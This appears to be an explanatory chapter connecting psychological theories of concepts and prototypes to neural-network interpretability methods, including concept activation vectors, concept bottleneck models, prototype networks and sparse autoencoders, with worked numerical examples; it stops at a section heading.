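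A 2006 study, in which Murphy also took part, found the opposite, that properties of the noun were available significantly earlier than emergent ones. It made people respond quickly, at set moments, and measured their accuracy at each. Jönsson and Hampton think the earlier result reflected relevance, since boiling is relevant to whether celery is soft but not to whether it is green. The 2006 method is better suited to the question because participants could not choose how long to think, and its results fit a process that begins with the noun's prototype.

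### The modifier effect

*Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults* (Connolly, Fodor and colleagues, 2007) tested whether a noun's typical properties carry over to a combined concept unless the modifier gives a reason to change them. We might expect this if people build the combined concept from the noun's prototype. Participants rated how likely sentences were to be true, with different people seeing different versions of each sentence. "Penguins live in cold climates" received higher ratings than "Solitary penguins live in cold climates", although being solitary has no obvious connection with climate. Ratings fell even when the modifier was true of all penguins, as in "flightless penguins", and they also fell with two unusual modifiers, as in "solitary migrant penguins".

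This is the modifier effect. Connolly and colleagues took it as evidence against every prototype model of combination, because they believed all such models require typical properties to carry over by default. They also argued that this default would be a bad strategy, since each added modifier takes the phrase further from the ordinary noun. They preferred Fodor's view that concepts are atoms, which stay unchanged when they combine. On this view, people use general knowledge to judge what solitary penguins are like.

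Jönsson and Hampton question how large the effect is. When they showed people both versions of a sentence together and allowed "equally likely" as an answer, people chose it 69 per cent of the time with a typical modifier, 61 per cent with an unusual one and 60 per cent with two unusual ones. Those who preferred the unmodified sentence usually said either that it was the more sensible thing to say or that they knew something relevant, such as that unripe peaches are less juicy. Each reason accounted for at least one in ten of all comparisons. These results are good evidence that people often carry properties over to the combined concept, but seeing the sentences together may have encouraged consistent answers, and people gave their reasons only afterwards.

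Another reply is that prototype models do not require properties to keep their full weight in a combined concept. In the apple example, shape has 0.5 of a total weight of 1.75, or 29 per cent. When "red" doubles the weight of colour, the share of shape falls to 18 per cent. In the composite model, a feature that only the noun has loses half its weight unless it is necessary. But these weights measure how much a feature contributes to typicality, whereas Connolly's participants judged how likely a sentence was to be true. Jönsson and Hampton acknowledge that linking the two requires a further assumption. Without it, the models don't predict the effect, so the reply gives them little support even though it protects them from refutation.

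Better evidence for prototypes comes from the prediction that a noun's stronger properties remain the stronger ones when the noun is modified. Jönsson and Hampton, in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, found the modifier effect again and showed that it depended on how typical the modifier was. As predicted, ratings for the plain and modified nouns also correlated, at 0.41 with one unusual modifier and 0.45 with two. We would expect some correlation if people start from the noun's prototype, but correlations of this size leave about 80 per cent of the variation unexplained. People who apply general knowledge after combining the concepts could produce the same pattern.

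Jönsson and Hampton also found that when people preferred one sentence to the other, they thought "All strawberries have seeds" was more likely to be true than "All Lithuanian strawberries have seeds". This is an error, because if all strawberries have seeds, the Lithuanian ones do too. Jönsson and Hampton call it the inverse conjunction fallacy and argue that people are judging by resemblance to a typical strawberry. Connolly and colleagues' model gives no reason to expect this particular error, though they could say that general knowledge misleads people after they have combined the concepts.

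Carrying properties over is not necessarily a bad strategy either. If we know nothing about how Lithuanian strawberries differ from others, the best estimate of how many have seeds is the proportion among strawberries in general. We should be less confident in that estimate when the modifier picks out a smaller group, which would account for the stronger effect of unusual modifiers. Jönsson and Hampton doubt that people reason this way. A simpler explanation is that people are less confident about anything unfamiliar. In that case, the modifier effect would not favour either theory of how concepts combine.

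### Quantum-probability models

The physicist Diederik Aerts and others have fitted Hampton's data with mathematics borrowed from quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. In a simple version, the mental state for a combined concept is an equal mixture of the states for its parts, and the probability that a person accepts an item is

P(combination) = ½ × (P(A) + P(B)) + interference

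The interference term can be positive or negative. Suppose 90 per cent of people (an invented figure) call a lift a machine and 54 per cent call it a vehicle. The average is 72 per cent, and interference of 10 percentage points raises this to the observed 82 per cent.

The main criticism is that the interference is estimated from the data the model is meant to explain. If researchers can choose a new value for each item, a close fit is weak evidence that people combine concepts in this way. The formula also doesn't explain why a lift needs 10 points and another item a different amount, whereas the composite model at least relates the result to features of machines and vehicles. If small departures from logic in the ratings are measurement error, a model that reproduces them exactly is fitting noise.

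The interference cannot be larger than the square root of P(A) × P(B). For the mushroom this limit is zero, because nobody called it a fruit. The formula therefore predicts that 5 per cent of people would accept a mushroom as "either a fruit or a vegetable", but 50 per cent did. Explaining the difference would require a further assumption, for example that hearing the two words together changes what people count as a fruit or a vegetable.

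## Concepts supplied by people: concept vectors and concept bottleneck models

People can supply a concept to an explanation method in two ways. They can collect examples of it, such as photographs of striped things, and look for a matching pattern in the activations of a trained network. Or they can label training images with the concept and train a new network to predict those labels before it predicts anything else. Either way, the machine concept has a human name from the start, but whether it includes the things people would include depends on the examples or labels and on the shape the method allows a concept to have.

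### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector to answer questions such as whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. The method has six steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, and some random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
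3. Train a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary, to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept's side. This is the concept vector.
5. For each photograph of a zebra, work out whether a small step along the vector would raise the network's score for "zebra".
6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would.

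Step 5 uses the gradient, a list of how fast the zebra score changes as each unit's activation increases. Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). Moving the activations along the concept vector then changes the zebra score at a rate of 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4. This rate is positive, so the photograph counts towards the share. If 80 out of 100 zebra photographs count, the final score is 0.8.

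The score depends only on the sign of each rate, so a photograph with a rate of 0.4 counts as much as one with a rate of 40. The score can therefore be 1 even if stripes have only a tiny effect on the output for every photograph. The calculation is still better evidence of what the network uses than a correlation would be, because it follows a change in the activations through to the output. But the change is hypothetical, and there may be no image that would produce it.

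Training on two sets of random images also produces a concept vector. If a layer has more units than there are images, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random images each time. They then test whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value at which moving along the vector raises the model's zebra output as often as it lowers it. This test ruled out "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer.

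The test can show that a direction consistently affects the class, but it cannot show that the direction represents the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues ranked photographs of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the executives in the example photographs wore suits. The vector captures whatever the examples share that random images lack, including things that the person who chose them never noticed.

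The vector also depends on the images used for contrast. If researchers replace the random images with pictures of dots and mesh, the vector represents what distinguishes stripes from other textures. Human typicality judgments depend on contrast in a similar way. Rosch and Mervis's students judged letter strings less typical when the strings overlapped with a contrasting category.

Some results were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others revealed associations in the training data. The concept "female" mattered for aprons, and arms mattered for dumbbells. The dumbbell result required only 30 example pictures per concept.

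A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the scores are faithful. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. They estimated how much each network relied on the pictures by testing it without captions, and the concept scores closely followed these estimates. However, captions are very different from the objects pictured, and two concepts that usually occur together would be harder to separate.

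### A linear boundary as a pair of prototypes

The flat boundary connects concept vectors with prototype theory, because choosing the nearer of two prototypes always produces a flat boundary, as in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces. If p is the prototype of striped things and q the prototype of everything else, the boundary is at right angles to p − q, so p − q is a concept vector. If p is (4, 5) and q is (1, 1), then p − q is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example.

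The reverse also holds. If we pick any point on the concept's side of a flat boundary and its mirror image on the other side, everything on the concept's side is nearer to the first point. Classifying by a concept vector is therefore equivalent to choosing the nearer of two prototypes, although for a trained classifier these need not be the averages of its examples. The weighted-feature version of prototype theory is also linear. The invented prototype of furniture, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6, is a linear classifier with the vector (3, 2, 2, 1).

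The match with psychology is incomplete. One of the two prototypes stands for random images, and people are unlikely to store a summary of everything that isn't striped. An image's position along the vector also has no upper limit, so the best example is the most extreme one. This suits a concept such as "bully", where people treat the extreme case as the most typical, but not a concept whose best examples are average.

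A flat boundary makes a category easier to learn, though Medin and Schaffer's cards showed that people can learn categories without one. *Exemplar models can't see the forest for the trees* reports an experiment with three types of category, each based on eight examples and matched for the distances within and between categories. Participants learned and generalised significantly better when a diagonal line separated the two classes than when no straight line could. A concept vector may therefore be a reasonable model of the categories that people find easy, though not of all the categories they can learn.

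### Concept activation regions

A network may arrange its activations so that no concept vector separates examples of a concept from other examples. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) give the example of a network that sorts pictures of tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its training requires it to separate the four species, but not to separate striped animals from plain ones.

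Suppose that, in a layer with two units, tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), the corners of a square. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can identify every species. But the striped animals and the plain ones both average (0, 0). The difference between the averages is therefore zero, which leaves no direction to use as a concept vector. No straight line can separate the two groups either, because (0, 0) is halfway between the animals in each group.

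Crabbé and van der Schaar let a concept occupy a region made up of several clusters. They start by calculating a density:

density = average similarity to the concept's examples − average similarity to the counterexamples

A kernel is a function that measures similarity, and the kernels they favour give lower values as distance increases. Suppose the kernel is exp(−distance²) and a new picture is at (0.8, 0.9). Its similarity is 0.951 to the tiger, 0.001 to the zebra, 0.026 to the lion and 0.039 to the cow. The density is 0.476 − 0.032, or about 0.44. Because this is positive, the picture falls in the region for stripes, even though it is far from the zebra.

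Crabbé and van der Schaar's method is very close to an exemplar model. They use as many counterexamples as examples, so the density is positive exactly when the summed similarity to the examples exceeds the summed similarity to the counterexamples. With the same similarity function, the generalized context model gives the concept a probability above one half in the same cases.

In practice, a support vector classifier sets the region's boundary, using only some of the examples and weighting them unequally. The examples it keeps tend to lie near the boundary, so a person who classified this way would remember mainly the borderline cases.

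Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2007) described kernel methods as closely related to exemplar theories of categorization, and in *Does Cognitive Science Need Kernels?* (2009) they argued that this relation gives the methods some psychological plausibility. But sharing a formula doesn't give a model the same concepts as people, because distances between its activations need not reflect how similar things seem to them.

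Crabbé and van der Schaar compared concept regions with concept vectors on networks trained on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples and 200 counterexamples of each concept. The regions identified concepts in new inputs substantially more accurately than the vectors did, especially in the deeper layers.

They also compared both methods' scores for whole classes with the proportion of each class that has the concept according to human labels. The region score, which is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region, correlated with this proportion at 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The correlations for the vector score were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

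This comparison favours regions by design, because the region score estimates how many crows have black wings, which is what the labels record. The vector score estimates whether a shift towards "black wings" would make the network more confident that an image shows a crow. If a network represented every crow's wings correctly but never used them to identify crows, a high region score would match people's labels but mislead them about the network. However, the vector score linked American crows with yellow wings, which could be a real quirk of the network but seems at least as likely to result from a poorly fitting vector.

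A medical example raises the same issue. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on data from 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Doctors give such cancers a grade from 1 to 5. The network's inputs did not include this grade, yet classifiers could read each grade from its activations with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. They conclude that the network had discovered the grades, but doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the inputs, so the activations may just have preserved those scores. The classifiers in this example used flat boundaries, so concept vectors would have been enough.

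### Concept bottleneck models

The designers of a concept bottleneck model reserve a unit for each concept, so nobody has to search for the concept afterwards. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the idea to attribute-based methods from 2009, when researchers recognised faces and animals by first predicting their attributes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its present name and a simple method for applying it to modern networks. The designers choose one layer, give it as many units as there are concepts, and train each unit to predict one concept. The later layers receive only the concept scores. If g turns an image into concept scores and f turns the scores into an answer, the prediction is f(g(image)).

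There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to predict the answer from the labels themselves. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that g produces. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

total loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is zero, nothing holds the units to their concepts and the model is an ordinary network.

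Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. They also tested them on identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on the X-rays and less accurate on the birds.

| Training | Birds misidentified | Error in the attributes |
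|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3%, read off by linear classifiers |

The figures in the last column look better than they are, because only about one attribute in ten is present in a typical bird. A model that always answered "no" would therefore be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it combines the share of predicted attributes that are right with the share of real attributes that the model finds. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for linear classifiers, much like those that produce concept vectors, applied to the ordinary network. So the ordinary network also represented many of the attributes, but less clearly.

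### Correcting a concept

If a concept score is wrong, a user can correct it and see how the answer changes. Suppose a railway classifier calculates danger as 2 × "near the track" + 1 × "walking" − 2, and reports danger if the result is positive. For one photograph, it scores "near the track" at 0.9 and "walking" at 0.6, so the result is 0.4 and it reports danger. A user who sees that the person is on a distant footpath sets the first score to 0. The result becomes −1.4, and the classifier no longer reports danger.

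Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the recorded labels. On the X-rays, where severity runs from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped most after independent training, because f had learned from the same kind of labels. When joint training gave the concepts too little weight, correcting the scores made the answers slightly worse.

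Correcting a concept's score changes a number inside the model, and the effect on the model's prediction may not match the effect of changing the concept in the world. If swelling tends to accompany arthritis, correcting the score for swelling may improve the diagnosis, although reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis.

Bottlenecks can also reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. Many species have black wings, so a unit for black wings learns from examples against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any one of them. Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to help this way.

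They think the models suit fields that define a task by standard concepts, as radiologists do when they grade arthritis. Danger on a railway has no such agreed definition. Crabbé and van der Schaar make the related objection that designers must know which concepts matter before they train the model.

### Labels that leave out atypical birds

The bird attributes came from crowdworkers who weren't experts, and only one worker gave each label. Some called a belly red and others called it rufous, a reddish brown. To remove this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had.

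The vote also removes differences between birds of the same species. In some species the females or the young look unlike the adult males, and if most of the photographs show adult males, the vote gives every female the male's colours. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions due to sex, age and hidden body parts, but consider the approximation mostly accurate for these photographs. Atypical birds are still mislabelled, because the vote gives each bird the attributes of its species' prototype. A unit named "black wings" therefore learns something closer to "belongs to a species that usually has black wings".

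The error rates in the table use the same kind of labels, so a model that correctly detected brown wings on an unusual crow would be marked wrong. The labels also help the simulated corrections, because each correction supplies the usual attributes of the right species, and these strongly suggest the answer even if the bird in the photograph looks different. Koh and colleagues call the correction results optimistic for this reason, and because real users make mistakes. Crabbé and van der Schaar took their bird concepts from the same procedure.

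The X-ray labels describe individual knees, but some of them are assumed. Radiologists looked for most of the signs only in patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the dataset records those signs as absent for everyone else.

### Leakage

Even with accurate labels, a concept score can carry information beyond the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network gives zebras a score of 0.95 for "striped" and tigers a score of 0.85. Both scores are correct, since both round to "yes". But the next layer can use a cut-off of 0.9 to tell the two animals apart, although people would call both striped. A reader would probably take 0.85 to mean that the tiger's stripes are fainter. If the reader corrects the score to 1 because the tiger is plainly striped, the network will classify it as a zebra.

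*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to the training objective, which requires an ordinary bottleneck model to predict the concept from its unit but doesn't stop the unit from carrying other information. The paper describes a "minimal" version that must also predict the unit's value from the concept. Zebras and tigers have the same label for stripes, so any difference between their scores counts as an error in this version. If the labels are only "yes" or "no", this would presumably also remove differences that people care about, such as the one between bold and faint stripes, and the scores might then contain no information about typicality.

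Joint training is the most prone to leakage, because the error in the answer also shapes the concept scores. This may partly explain why the joint model identified more birds than the other bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues say that it could modify the concepts to improve its performance. Under independent training, f cannot learn from leaked information because its only training inputs are the labels, but this reduces accuracy. Passing on only "yes" or "no" would stop the leak in the zebra example, but it may not prevent all leakage, since *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites work on removing leakage from models that already do this.

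### Recent versions

Labelling every training image is expensive, so since about 2023 many designers have instead used networks such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to give matching pictures and texts similar embeddings. A designer can write "black wings" and use the similarity between the phrase and each photograph as the concept score. According to *CHOQOLATE*, CLIP has become the most common basis for bottleneck models. This avoids the majority vote, but the meaning of "black wings" now comes from how people use the phrase in captions, and without labels for individual images nobody can check whether the scores are right.

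Researchers have also combined concept vectors with bottlenecks. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) build a bottleneck on the activations of an existing network by giving each concept a list of weights, which works as a concept vector. Researchers are still examining how far to trust such combinations. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies bottlenecks added to trained networks, and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studies how useful bottlenecks are to the people who use them.

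All these versions of the bottleneck model lose accuracy if the concept list omits something the task requires. Designers can add a side channel that carries other information past the bottleneck, but the channel may also carry information about the listed concepts. Correcting a concept's score then leaves the channel's information about that concept unchanged, and that information can still affect the prediction.

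Parisini and colleagues propose a way to detect the gap. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. As one distance grows, the other should shrink. But digging straight down on a round Earth brings a traveller closer to both poles, so a third concept, depth, upsets the expected relation between the first two.

The test looks for conflicting signs among three similarities. Suppose the two known concepts have a similarity of −0.5, and each has a similarity of −0.6 to another direction in the activations. The product of the last two is +0.36, which conflicts with the negative similarity between the known concepts. In 50 simulations of each world, the measure was higher for a round Earth than a flat one, but only when it gave more weight to directions that affected the answer. Ordinary angles between the vectors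 did not reliably distinguish the two worlds. The test finds a direction missing from the list of concepts, but a person still has to work out what that direction means.

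## Concepts found in the model: clusters, prototypes and sparse features

The candidates for the missing concept in Parisini and colleagues' test came from a sparse autoencoder, which finds directions in a network's activations without human labels. Several other methods also start from the network rather than from people's examples. Such methods can find concepts that nobody thought to list, such as a watermark that a classifier relies on, but someone then has to work out what each concept is, usually from a few images or pieces of text.

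### Clusters of image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE, which explains one class of an image classifier at a time. For the class "police van", it works like this:

1. Take 50 images of police vans and divide each into 15, 50 and then 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize each segment to the size of a full image, run it through the network and record its activations at one layer.
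3. Group the segments with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves each centre to the average of its points.
4. Discard segments that are far from the centre of their cluster.
5. Score each cluster's importance for "police van" in the same way as a concept vector.

The centre of a cluster is an average of its members, so it is a prototype in the psychologist's sense. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of these methods, says the centres also serve as concept vectors. Because k-means assigns each segment to the nearest centre, the clusters occupy convex regions, like natural concepts in Gärdenfors's theory.

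Step 4 makes the clusters easier to interpret by removing their least typical members. Ghorbani and colleagues want to exclude things like a patch of grass that appears in only one photograph. But it could also remove an unusual wheel from a cluster of wheels, whereas people still count an atypical bird, such as a penguin, as a bird.

ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training images the researchers checked, 48 contained a jersey. They also pasted pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random onto blank images. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network still recognised more than 80 per cent of these images. It classified scattered pieces of zebra skin as a zebra, which few people would do.

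### Adding up non-negative parts

In ACE, each segment belongs to only one cluster, so a segment that shows both a hand and a saw has to count as one or the other. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid this by treating each activation as a sum of concepts. They collect images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not the network is right, because they want to explain the network and not the labels. They then cut random crops from the images and put the crops' activations in a table A, with one row per crop. The method looks for two smaller tables, U and W, so that

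A ≈ U × Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. (The ᵀ means that W's rows and columns swap places.) Suppose a layer has three units and the method finds the concepts (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A crop with the activation (4, 3, 3) then contains two parts of the first concept and one part of the second, because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3). Since no entry in U or W is negative, one concept can't cancel another.

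In one CRAFT example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. A heat map showed which pixels mattered but not why. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which the researchers interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in photographs of people using shovels.

Some concepts are hard to interpret because the later layers of a network merge different things that belong to the same class. CRAFT can divide such a concept into sub-concepts by repeating its procedure in an earlier layer. For this it uses only the 10 per cent of crops in which the concept is strongest, so the sub-concepts may not describe weaker examples.

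### Prototype networks that store exemplars

ACE and CRAFT explain networks that are already trained. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) instead designed ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images by comparing them with stored "prototypes". They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species.

The network first turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each with its own list of activations. For each prototype, it finds the closest patch and calculates

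similarity = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε))

where d is the distance from the prototype to that patch and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 at a distance of 0, 4.6 at 0.1 and 0.7 at 1. The score for a species is a weighted sum of the similarities:

score = sum of weight × similarity

In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored head, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing. With weights of 1, these two prototypes would add 10.891 to the score for that species. Training pushes the weights of other species' prototypes close to zero, so the score for a species depends mainly on how much the bird resembles that species' own prototypes.

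A prototype starts as a point that the network can move freely, and training pulls patches from the right species towards it. At this stage, it could be a summary that matches no actual bird. The designers then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that they can show people what it looks like. After that, the "prototype" is a stored patch from a photograph of one particular bird, and therefore an exemplar.

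ProtoPNet still differs somewhat from an exemplar model of human categorization, because its ten patches for a species can come from ten different photographs. Together they describe a composite bird that may never have existed, so in this respect the full set is more like a prototype than any single patch is.

ProtoPNet also treats missing parts differently from Medin and Schaffer's context model. Both models multiply similarities if ProtoPNet's weights are 1 for a species' own prototypes and 0 for the rest, because the network adds logarithms and then takes the exponential of the sum when it computes probabilities. But a complete mismatch multiplies the total by nearly zero in the context model and by about one in ProtoPNet. A bird without a woodpecker's head therefore gains almost nothing from the head prototype, but no single mismatch can rule out classifying it as a woodpecker.

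The comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the answer, which is an advantage over explanations that researchers add afterwards. On birds, the six versions were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were based on, and two were more accurate. But a reader can't tell from a picture of a stored wing whether its colour, pattern or outline produced the match.

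### How typical is a prediction?

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) uses "prototype" in a sense much closer to the psychologist's. Its method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), summarises the reasons for a network's predictions. For every training image of a class, PCX calculates how much each concept contributed to the prediction, giving one list of contributions, ν, per image. In the paper's experiments, each concept is a single unit.

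The method then describes all the lists for a class with a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped clouds:

p(ν) = λ₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each cloud N has a centre μ, a spread Σ and a share λ of the total. The centre is the prototype. It doesn't have to match any real image, but PCX displays the closest one as an illustration. A class can have several prototypes. For example, the developers' summary, Fraunhofer HHI's *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations*, says that a prototype of the class "dog" could correspond to one breed.

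For a new image, log p(ν) measures how typical the prediction is. The difference between ν and the nearest centre shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. In one example from Dreyer and colleagues, the network relied more than usual on water and less than usual on the colour red for an image of a flamingo.

As an invented example, suppose red usually contributes 0.6 and water 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no correlation between them. A new flamingo has contributions of 0.4 from each. Both are two standard deviations from the centre, so log p is lower than at the centre by (2² + 2²) ÷ 2 = 4. If water's contribution had a standard deviation of 0.2, the drop would be only (2² + 1²) ÷ 2 = 2.5.

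The score therefore depends on how much a category varies as well as on the distance from its centre. A mixture fitted to the sizes of pizzas and quarters would put Rips's in-between object with the pizzas, because pizza sizes vary more. Most of his participants put it there too.

PCX measures how common the concepts a network relies on are among the training images, but a common concept can still be a bad basis for a prediction. For the class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a watermark that covered the whole image, so a carton without a watermark would tend to look less typical. A group of images showing cats in cartons was far from the prototype, and the network had learned to use the cats as evidence for "carton". When the researchers allowed more prototypes, these images got their own, so whether they count as outliers or as a normal kind of carton depends on how many prototypes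 the researchers choose.

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the typicality score could identify images from related classes, such as other cats, as outliers. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the three networks scored 71, 79 and 83 with lists of contributions, and between 54 and 61 with lists of activations. The contributions, which show what a network uses, therefore seem to distinguish its categories better than the activations, which show only what it detects. The method needs a good number of images per class, because estimates of the spread become unstable when there are few.

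### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers studying language models mostly use a different method, the sparse autoencoder, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying theory that a network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions.

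The literature calls the directions "features" or "latents". A sparse autoencoder's feature is a machine concept that may or may not correspond to a feature in the psychologist's sense, which is a property such as having feathers. But the method does represent each input much as a psychologist's feature list would, with a few features from a large vocabulary and how strongly each is present.

The method has two parts. An encoder turns an activation a into a long list of feature values f, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

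f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the b's are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = |a − â|² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most feature values to zero, and λ sets its strength.

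As a small invented example, take a layer with two units and a dictionary of three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each direction has a length of 1, λ is 0.1 and the constants are zero. The encoder calculates

- f₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)
- f₂ = ReLU(a₂ − 2a₁)
- f₃ = ReLU(0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂).

For the activation (3, 4), this gives f = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The values (3, 4, 0) would also rebuild the activation exactly, but their penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Training therefore favours the one-feature description.

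This penalty also tends to make the values too small, so newer versions control sparsity in other ways. One version keeps a fixed number of features per input, and another learns a threshold for each feature, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026).

Real dictionaries are much larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used one with about 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9b. Fewer than 60 features were active at a time. In a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 15 per cent of the features never became active. Such a feature may be useless, or it may represent something too rare to appear in the sample.

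*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random features with 100 random units. The features were significantly easier to interpret on average and responded to more specific things. This supports using sparse autoencoders rather than inspecting single units, but it doesn't show that the autoencoders find the concepts the model uses.

### Splitting

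A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a "maths" feature may split into "algebra" and "geometry" features. In one dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L".

Splitting can be harmless, since people also have concepts of both birds and robins, and which is more useful depends on the situation. But it makes the number of concepts a network seems to have depend partly on the size of the dictionary. And if a large dictionary contains "algebra" and "geometry" but no longer contains "maths", it has lost a category that people would keep.

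### Absorption

Feature absorption is more serious because the general feature seems intact but is inactive for some tokens it should cover. In another dictionary for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active for most tokens that start with "S" but not for "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" each have their own direction of length 1, at right angles to each other. An ordinary S word activates only the first direction, while "short" activates both. There are two ways to rebuild the activations exactly:

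| Word | Separate features | Total | With absorption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word | "Starts with S" at 1 | 1 | "Starts with S" at 1 | 1 |
| "Short" | "Starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 | "Short" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

With absorption, the "short" feature points halfway between the two directions, so it also encodes that the word starts with "S". One feature replaces two and the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, but the description is harder for people to understand.

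Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data that contained four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

Removing the "short" feature strongly affected the language model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of that feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model still had the information that "short" starts with "S", but the feature that seemed to represent starting with "S" did not activate.

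They found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several specific features together absorb the general one, or where the general feature is only weakly active.

By contrast, people normally still count something as a member of a general category when they have a more specific concept for it. Someone who recognises a robin can also say that it is a bird.

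People also make mistakes about inclusion, but in a different pattern. Hampton found that they may count a car seat as a chair but not as furniture, probably because it is not much like typical furniture. Absorption can leave out an ordinary member just because the dictionary has a separate feature for it. If a bird feature worked like the "starts with S" feature, it might respond to finches and penguins but not to robins.

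This matters for anyone who uses a feature as an alarm. If a railway company monitors a feature for "person near the track", and the dictionary also has a feature for track workers in orange jackets, the alarm might stay silent for every track worker. Chanin and colleagues raise the same concern about using features to detect bias or deception in language models.

### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

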